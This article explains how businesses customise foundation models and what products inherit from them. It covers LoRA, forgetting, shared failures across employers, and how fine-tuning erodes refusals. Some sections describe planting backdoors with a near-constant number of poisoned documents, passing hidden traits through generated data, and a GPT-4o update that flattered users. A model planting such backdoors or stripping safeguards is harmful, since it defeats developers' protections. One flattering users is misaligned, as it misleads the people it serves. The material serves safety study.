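Adapters are also small enough to store one for each user. Thinking Machines counts about 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, which take up 6 megabytes at 16 bits each. Adapters for a million users would take up 6 terabytes, compared with 16,000 terabytes for a million full copies of the model.

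For most personal details, though, stored text is the better choice. If a patient asks the firm to forget that she needs step-free access, it can delete one line from its notes. An adapter has no such line, so the firm would have to delete the whole adapter and train a new one on the remaining data. An adapter also works only with the weights it was trained on, while the notes can be given to any model. Personal adapters make more sense for habits that are hard to put into words, such as a novelist's prose style, but the user still has to supply enough examples.

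### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised fine-tuning datasets. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store and, in some experiments, when training used large batches. Raising the rank solved the storage problem but not the large-batch problem.

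We can roughly estimate when an adapter will run out of capacity. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and each token of ordinary text contains about 1 bit that the model could not have predicted. If the clinic's 2,000 conversations average 500 tokens, they contain about a million bits, and the rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could store 6 million. Ten billion tokens of medical papers would need about 5 billion parameters, more than half the number in the whole model. The estimate is crude, because a model can learn a great deal from a text without memorising it, and the figure of 2 bits comes from long training on artificial data.

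Results also depend on which layers get the adapters. Hu and colleagues put them only on the attention matrices, which the network uses to compare tokens with one another, and many others did the same. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by putting adapters on the layers of ordinary neurons, which hold most of the weights. An adapter with 240 million parameters on those layers beat one with 250 million on the attention matrices alone.

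LoRA does especially well in reinforcement learning (RL), where it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. In one of the Thinking Machines experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per reward, it had at most 320,000 bits to learn. A review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), describes another experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned from human feedback. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that in RL on mathematics, raising α gave the best results, while raising the learning rate often made the model worse.

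*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several older comparisons that were less favourable to LoRA. Across more than 100 tasks with a small Google model, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. On code and mathematics with Llama 2 7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 also did worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 matched it on instruction data but not in continued pretraining, which uses much more text.

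Some of these gaps may come from poor settings. He et al. ran more than 3,000 experiments with LoRA and 20 of its variants, and found that the learning rate affected the results far more than any other setting. With good settings, ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of the variants designed to improve on it. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage.

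A result from July 2026 is harder to explain. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* trained Qwen3-8B on conversations in which an assistant follows a procedure with many steps, such as handling an insurance claim. An AI judge scored 200 test conversations for each version of the model. On insurance, the fully fine-tuned model scored 4.47 for completing the task, while the rank-128 LoRA model scored only 2.10. The gap was less than half as large on technical support for Zoom. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 barely narrowed the average gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

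Limited adapter capacity is an unlikely cause. On a model of this size, a rank-128 adapter covering every layer has about 350 million parameters, and there were only 2,700 insurance conversations. The two studies also measured different things. Thinking Machines mostly measured average loss per token in its SFT experiments, and a model can predict nearly every token well but still miss the one step that decides a claim. A firm that wants to teach a long procedure should therefore test whether the model completes it, even if its loss is low. LoRA is very likely enough to match the clinic's brisk tone.

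### Forgetting

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This forgetting can also weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

Models fine-tuned with LoRA usually forget less than fully fine-tuned ones. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined versions of Llama 2 7B that had learned code or mathematics, and measured forgetting with three general tests of common sense and science. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, RoBERTa, on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting in every case. The RoBERTa models reached the same accuracy on the new task with both methods, so those trained with LoRA did not forget less simply because they had learned less.

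But the advantage depends on α and the learning rate. With some settings, LoRA models that were just as accurate on the new task forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues traced this forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. A weight matrix can be broken down into a list of directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to the existing directions, while LoRA tends to add strong new ones unlike any of the originals. When the researchers weakened these new directions after training, the model recovered much of its general language ability and lost very little on the new task.

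Intruder dimensions build up when a firm trains the same model on one task after another. In an experiment with this kind of sequential training, LoRA models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than fully fine-tuned models did. A firm can avoid the problem by training a separate adapter for each task, always starting from the original weights.

Forgetting may also happen mostly in certain layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 1 to 32 billion parameters before and after SFT. The middle layers stayed much the same, while roughly the last fifth changed sharply. The researchers think new material overwrites old material in those last layers. When they applied LoRA only to middle layers, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.5%, against 28% for standard LoRA. That makes the middle layers a good place to train,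 but a mathematics score doesn't directly measure how much else the model forgot.

### Teaching facts

Fine-tuning is a risky way to add facts. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which forcing new knowledge into a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made it invent more facts. They also cite evidence that SFT changes how confidently a model answers more than where it stores facts.

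Together, these findings suggest how the errors arise. Suppose the clinic's training conversations often give a doctor's room number. The model may learn only some of the numbers, but it will learn to answer with a specific number. When a patient asks about a doctor who joined last week, it may make one up. Retrieval avoids this by putting the current room list into the context, and the clinic can correct the list when somebody moves.

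Continued pretraining is better suited than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teaching a model a whole field. It trains the model to predict every token of the field's own documents, as in the original pretraining, instead of only the answers to sample questions. A hospital group might use medical papers and treatment guidelines, which present the same ideas in many contexts. However, continued pretraining needs far more text than SFT, and SFT usually has to follow it so that the model uses its new knowledge in the right format.

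### Retraining DeepSeek-V4

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute combined both steps on a very large scale. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the institute retrained all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro for operations research, the mathematics of problems such as planning delivery routes or staff rotas. Each model has to read a description of a problem and write a program that finds the best solution with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

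For continued pretraining, the institute collected papers, textbooks and existing datasets, and generated more documents itself. For each one, its software created an optimisation problem, solved it with Gurobi and turned it into a business story. A model then had to write a program from the story alone, and the institute kept the document only if the program gave the same answer as Gurobi. Supervised fine-tuning used another 10,000 examples, which the institute generated with the model itself and then cleaned.

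The table gives V4-Flash's average score on four tests of operations research, with one attempt per problem. The second column is for prompts that also contained five worked examples.

| Version of V4-Flash | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| After SFT | 66.4% | 77.8% |
| After continued pretraining and SFT | 71.8% | 79.2% |

Without examples, the retrained model beat GPT-5.4-Mini, which scored 67.8%. But five examples in the context improved the original model by more than all the training did. When both models had the examples, training added only 3.2 points, and the original model did better on one of the four tests, which checks whether the program runs and finds the right value.

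Even with examples in the context, training still raised the score on the strictest test from 71.6% to 84.5%. That test checks whether the program has the same mathematical structure as a reference solution. Training also saves the cost of sending examples with every request. Results on OptiBench, another of the tests, are weaker evidence because the institute lists OptiBench itself as training material.

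With four attempts per problem, the larger V4-Pro improved from 70.2% to 77.3%. SFT alone raised it to 76.7%, so continued pretraining added much less than it had for Flash.

Cleaning the institute's set of 10,000 SFT examples worked better than adding more uncleaned ones. When the institute increased the uncleaned set from 10,000 to 50,000 examples, the score on OptiBench fell from 62.7% to 58.7%, below the original model's 63.3%. This is probably because the model had written the examples, so a larger set repeated more of its mistakes.

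The institute also tested how to limit forgetting. The mixture it used for continued pretraining was about three quarters operations research, and the rest was mathematics, code and general English. With that mixture, Flash's scores on six general tests changed by less than 2 points. With operations research alone, general scores fell by 10 to 15 points, and the model got no better at operations research.

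Retraining at this scale takes specialised engineers as well as data. Training V4-Pro at first used only 11.7% of the theoretical speed of the institute's Huawei chips, which spent much of their time passing data to one another. The institute rewrote large parts of the training software and raised the figure to 34.2%.

### Fine-tuning as a service

A business without such a cluster can upload examples, pay the developer to train the model on them, and use the new version through the API. The developer keeps the weights, so the business can't inspect the new version, move it to another host or keep it running after the developer withdraws it.

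OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, the company announced that it would restrict new training jobs. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

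Some customers depend on such models. In February, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on its Foundry platform for businesses already using it. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions. Both models date from 2024, so these customers keep their customisation but continue to use old weights.

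Open weights give a business more control. According to PyTorch, when Meta released Muse Spark Open, it also added the model to TorchTitan, a free training program, so that outsiders could apply supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to it. The business can keep the resulting weights indefinitely but has to find hardware for a very large model.

### Four ways to shape a model

Even on a very large model, a typical customer's training run needs little computation. Suppose the hospital group trains DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 10 million tokens and goes through them three times. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, this takes

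6 × 49 billion × 30 million ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, and the hospital group's run takes about a millionth as many. This matches the ratio of training tokens, 30 million to 33 trillion, because the model is the same size in both runs. LoRA would reduce the hospital group's compute by about another third. Memory does not shrink in the same way, because the group still has to load all 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each.

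| | Pretraining | Post-training | Further training by a customer | Context alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens of examples, plus the model's own attempts in RL | Often thousands of examples; far more text for continued pretraining | From one sentence to about a million tokens |
| Compute | About 10²⁵ operations for V4-Pro | Small for SFT; long RL runs can use much more | About a millionth of pretraining in the example above | No training, but every request has to process the text |
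| Who decides | The developer | Usually the developer | The customer, within the limits of the service or licence | The business and the user, within the developer's rules |
| What can change | Knowledge, languages and most basic skills | Behaviour as an assistant, reliability, safeguards and some skills | Style, format and skills in one field; sometimes safeguards | Facts, instructions and examples for the task at hand |
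| How long it lasts | As long as anyone uses the weights or a model built on them | As long as anyone uses the finished model | Until the customer drops it or, in a service, the developer retires the model | One request, unless the software sends the text again |
| How to undo it | Train again, at least in part | Return to an earlier checkpoint, if available | Remove the adapter or restore the original weights | Delete the text and start a new conversation |

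## What every product built on the same model inherits

A clinic, a law firm and a recruitment agency that customise the same model all start from the same weights. If those weights have a flaw that customisation doesn't remove, all three products will have it, and someone who uses all three may encounter it in each.

### The homogenisation argument

The argument for worrying about this has four steps:

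1. Many products run on a few foundation models.
2. Flaws in a shared model survive customisation.
3. The products therefore tend to fail the same people.
4. This is worse than the same number of failures spread at random, because someone whom one product fails can't get a better result from another.

The first step is plainly true, and experiments can test the next two. The last depends on the setting. Five music apps misjudging someone's taste does little harm, but a person wrongly rejected by five employers may go without work. Agreement is also sometimes right, since every hospital should turn down a surgeon with no medical degree.

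Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the pattern outcome homogenisation and measure it with a ratio:

H = share of people whom every system fails / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here f₁ to f_k are the failure rates of the k systems, and their product is the share of people every system would fail if the failures were independent. Independent failures give an H of 1. A higher H means that failures fall on the same people more often than they would by chance.

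Suppose five employers each reject 20% of applicants. If they decide independently, all five will reject 0.2⁵ of the applicants, or 0.032%. If they share one decision rule, all five will reject the same 20%, and H, the ratio of the second rate to the first, will be 0.2 / 0.00032, or 625.

Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose each of the five employers has its own system, but all the systems use the same model, which misreads the CVs of the 10% of applicants who trained abroad. Each employer rejects 80% of that group and 13.3% of everyone else, so its overall rejection rate is still 20%.

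| How the five employers decide | Applicants whom all five reject | H |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.032% | 1 |
| Separately, but with a shared weakness | 3.3% | 103 |
| With one shared decision rule | 20% | 625 |

An auditor who looked only at each employer's rejection rate couldn't tell these cases apart. The auditor could use H to distinguish them, but not to identify the cause. The middle row would look the same if the employers shared no software and 10% of applicants lacked a licence that the job usually required.

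### Does sharing a model raise the measure?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues first tested the effect of shared data. They trained small models on German credit records and US census records to predict outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models for different tasks learned either from the same people's records or from those of different people in the same population. Using the same people generally raised H, even though the models' error rates barely changed. In the census data, H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups can miss people whom every system fails.

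Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, starting either from random weights or from CLIP, an image model made by OpenAI. They expected the models built on CLIP to fail on the same photographs more often. Instead, the models trained from scratch had the highest H. Those models had seen only the celebrity photographs and may have picked up the same quirks from them. CLIP's much broader pretraining could have prevented this.

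The method of adaptation mattered too. Training a simple classifier on CLIP's fixed output led to a higher H than fine-tuning the whole network. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model, although the researchers could only compare groups of texts by gender in that case. A third method left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, yet produced about the same H as full fine-tuning. The proportion of weights two products share is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will fail together.

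CLIP and RoBERTa are very small by current standards, and most businesses now customise a model through its context. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, came closer to that situation by testing 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were clearly similar, but it was rare for every model to fail the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat. Five employers who write their own instructions for one model are therefore unlikely to decide exactly as if they shared one rule.

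The best evidence from real applicants concerns older technology. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used screening software from the same company, pymetrics. The software scores how applicants play online games and doesn't use a language model. Among people who applied for ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and the rate of rejection by every firm matched what independent decisions would produce.

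One likely reason for the overlap is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session can count against them at many firms. Still, when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, at least 52 models recommended each person. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

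### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid the problem by using different models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this helps less than one might expect. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they had neither in common.

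In one simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the rankings had been random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models to rank applicants, about 20% received none, although some of these applicants may have been poor candidates.

Their simulation of a whole job market, in which each employer had one vacancy and each applicant could accept only one offer, complicates the argument's last step. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model. The favoured applicants could choose among many offers, while others took the remaining vacancies. Employers did worse, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired at all.

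Shared mistakes also make AI judges less reliable. If a judge would have given the same wrong answer as the model it is checking, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company or family. A developer who uses one model to check another's safety could miss flaws that both models have.

But some questions are hard for all models, so agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove that the models learned the same flaw. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) analysed data from the same two leaderboards, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the unexplained agreement disappeared on the smaller leaderboard, but some remained on the larger one, where models tended to cluster by developer or family.

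The correction can also hide real overlap. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that test it just look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared once they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can explain away any pattern of agreement. The 60% figure therefore probably exaggerates the effect of shared training, but there is no neutral way to calculate by how much.

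Models also give similar answers to requests with no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one that compared time to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 10–20%, but this is not a fair baseline because the paired answers usually responded to different requests. Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Developers may have used the same data sources, or trained their models on text that other models wrote.

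### Biases

A bias in pretraining data can become a default in every product. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse. Unless the opening specified otherwise, the model tended to write about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse a man, more of the stories featured same-sex couples. A product's instructions can therefore change the default, but only if someone notices it.

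Bias can come from instruction training as well as pretraining. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky that found pretraining to be the largest factor, with instruction training second. The paper's own experiment shows that instruction training can matter a great deal. It compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models from ten developers. Each model repeatedly chose which of two invented applicants to interview, while the researchers varied one applicant's apparent race, sex and age.

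Bone and colleagues counted applicants as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model had independently favoured one applicant or the other with even odds, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

Much of the increase in agreement probably came from better judgement, since models that all recognise a strong application will agree more often. The match between an applicant and the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Checkpoints from Ai2's Olmo linked the increase in age bias to supervised fine-tuning.

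A product can inherit a bias that a developer added after pretraining, and several developers can add the same bias by using the same public post-training data. Bone and colleagues suggest that developers create their own data instead.

### Planted documents

Developers train foundation models on billions of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. An attacker could publish pages designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to corrupt, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

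In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed to create a backdoor was small and hardly changed. The same number of documents makes up a share of the largest dataset about 43 times smaller than its share of the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern when they planted examples in fine-tuning data.

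The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones, and a backdoor in a base model may not last through a developer's full post-training. If it does last, every product built on the model will contain it. The clinic's software firm would be unlikely to find it by testing, because ordinary booking requests don't contain the trigger. The firm also can't search the pretraining data of most models, so it relies on the developer to have searched it.

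### Traits hidden in generated data

A model can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them. Suppose the software firm tells its assistant to promote the clinic's paid services, has it write extra booking conversations, deletes any that mention those services, and trains an adapter on the rest. The adapter may still make the model more likely to promote them. Researchers call this subliminal learning when the data, such as lists of numbers, appears unrelated to the trait.

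*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. A student model, which starts from the same weights but never sees the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal.

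When trained on about 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and the student has to adjust its weights to match. A small adapter allows only simple changes, and Feng and colleagues suspect that a general liking for cats is a simpler way to match the teacher than learning many small number patterns.

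In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning depends on particular LoRA settings, because in their experiments it peaked at middle ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found that the peak disappeared when they chose the best learning rate for each rank, and that with much more data, transfer could occur even with full fine-tuning. The evidence now favours the view that LoRA strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it.

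Nief and colleagues also found that one student model, trained under a standard system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal when that prompt was present, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%. A hidden trait may therefore show up in one product and hardly at all in another with different instructions, even if both use the same weights.

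A shared starting point makes transfer much stronger. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that differed from the students in known ways. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every comparison student to name the teacher's animal, and the median increase in those cases.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase, in percentage points |
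|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These are very small models, and evidence from larger ones is mixed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank and colleagues (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher instructed to identify itself as GPT. After training on 100,000 of its outputs, a Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity, even though the researchers had excluded every such name from the data. Using a teacher from another family therefore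 lowers the risk but does not remove it.

Testing a student model only for its teacher's trait can miss a related one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of their evaluations, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own.

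Tang and colleagues also found that preferences transferred through on-policy distillation, in fewer training steps than through number lists. DeepSeek used a similar method to merge its specialist models, which had all started from one base model. Tang and colleagues' experiments involved harmless preferences and do not show that unwanted traits spread this way in DeepSeek's models, but the risk should be greatest when models share a starting point.

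### Improvements pass down too

Products built on a shared model can inherit safety work as well as flaws. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text that could help someone make biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones but did as well on unrelated tests. The gap persisted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which was meant to close it. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after much less training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in their context, so filtering offers less protection in a product that can search the web.

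Filtering seems to work less well against hacking. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that when Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model was still much better at hacking.

The difference may lie in what each task requires. Making a biological weapon depends partly on specialised facts, which a filter can remove. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Leaving material out of later training would also not remove what K3.1 Pro had inherited from K3.

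Developers can also add text to the pretraining data, as *Alignment Pretraining* did with synthetic documents about AI. A model the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* scored 45% on a measure of misaligned choices without the added documents, and 9% with documents about well-behaved AI. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the score. Post-training narrowed these differences without eliminating them, so a downstream developer would still inherit part of the benefit. The tests measured what models said they would do in described situations, which is weaker evidence of how an agent would act in a real one.

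### One update for every user

When a developer hosts a model, a single change can reach all of its users within days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

This flaw came from post-training. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

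The correction reached users just as quickly. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every business with a copy of the faulty weights would have had to replace them itself.

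## How further training can weaken safeguards

Products built on a shared model also inherit its refusals, but further training can weaken them, even when the data is harmless and the customer means no harm. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer who fine-tunes a model for a school app without realising that this also removes safety measures. The app might handle ordinary lessons well, so the customer would notice nothing until a pupil asked for something dangerous. Other people remove safeguards on purpose, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of open-weight models altered in this way.

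### Measuring the loss

To measure the loss, a tester sends the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and compares how often it gives a harmful answer:

change = harmful-response rate after − harmful-response rate before

Suppose the clinic's software firm uses 300 such requests. If the original model gives 6 harmful answers and the fine-tuned one gives 45, the rate has risen 13 percentage points, from 2% to 15%. The margin of error on that rise is about 4 points either way, so a rise of 1 or 2 points on a test of this size would prove little. The firm also has to keep the system prompt and the judge the same, or it could mistake the effect of changing them for the effect of fine-tuning.

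In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) measured this change in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned an image-capable version of Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures. Each run went through the data once. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and the table gives the share with the worst score.

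| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model's starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards more, so careless settings are part of the problem. Both models became more willing to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful subjects, so a firm that tested only questions about weapons could miss much of the damage.

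### Newer models and image generators

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much larger safety losses in two models released in 2024. They fine-tuned all the weights on 100 random examples from Alpaca. The harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the rate rose from 0% to 85.7% in a version of Llama trained on 256 additional refusals, and from 0% to 59.6% in one trained on about 10,000.

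These figures probably exaggerate what a careful customer would see. Guo and colleagues trained on the data five times in small batches, and Llama lost general ability as well. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and a firm would not use such a model. Qwen is better evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because with 100 examples it lost less than 5 points on MMLU while its harmful-response rate rose by 56 points.

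Image generators can lose their safeguards in the same way. Developers often protect these models by suppressing a concept such as nudity, either in the weights or in the way the network processes a prompt. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) applied eleven such methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model, then fine-tuned each protected version on ordinary captioned photographs. Automatic detectors checked the images each version produced from harmful prompts.

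After full fine-tuning, the methods ranged from 0.15 to 0.98 on the researchers' robustness score, where higher is better. The scores are safer as a ranking than as amounts of harm, because the researchers treat scores near 1 as a sign that no safety was lost, but their published formula gives 0.5 to a model whose safety has not changed.

Language made a large difference. One method, ESD, scored 0.68 after training on the general photographs but averaged only 0.29 after training in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi. Versions of ESD on two newer Stable Diffusion models also became less safe. After the general training, all eleven models produced more realistic pictures and followed prompts at least as well as before, so a customer who judged the result by its quality would think the training had gone well.

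### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes this view to a 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues. A refusal typically opens with words such as "I'm sorry", and once those words are in the context, the most likely continuation is the rest of a refusal. The examples in the Alpaca dataset open by answering the request, so training on them makes the model more likely to start answering any request, including harmful ones.

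Guo and colleagues tested this by making fine-tuned versions of Llama begin each reply with an apology, without changing their weights further. In the version with 10,000 extra refusals, the harmful-response rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. In the version with 256, it fell from 85.7% to 34.8%. So the opening strongly affects whether a reply turns harmful, but the second model still often gave harmful replies after apologising.

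Guo and colleagues favour a second explanation, that the fine-tuned network still recognises a harmful request but training has disturbed the later layers, which turn this recognition into a refusal. They looked at which words each layer favoured just before the model began its reply. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusing still grew through the later layers, but support for answering grew earlier and ended up stronger.

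They also copied the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last layer's output almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would carry over nearly any difference between two models. The speed of repair is more convincing. After 100 examples had damaged the model, training on 10 refusals brought the rate back to 0%, and after 5,000 examples, 50 refusals were enough. Ten examples can't teach a network to recognise every kind of harm, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

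The third explanation is that refusals and ordinary abilities share the same weights, so improving one can damage the other. For a small training step with learning rate η,

change in refusal loss ≈ −η × (g_task · g_refusal)

Each g is a gradient, a list of how quickly a loss rises as each weight increases. Suppose a network has two weights, g_task is (2, 1), g_refusal is (−1, 0.5) and η is 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the step that improves the task raises the refusal loss by 0.15. If g_refusal were (1, 0.5) instead, the same step would lower that loss by 0.25.

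Avoiding training examples whose gradients conflict strongly with refusing can reduce the damage to safeguards, but does not prevent it. Some researchers have blamed the damage on a few such examples, which look harmless. Guo and colleagues used two methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Llama's harmful-response rate still reached 52.7% after training on one set and 66.7% after training on the other, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A milder version of the explanation remains possible, since even the least conflicting examples may push slightly against refusing, and these small effects could add up across many examples.

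The first two explanations fit together well, since a disturbed route to refusal would show up in the first token of the reply. Both also fit the quick repair better than the idea that fine-tuning erases the model's knowledge of harm. But Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones could behave differently.

### Emergent misalignment

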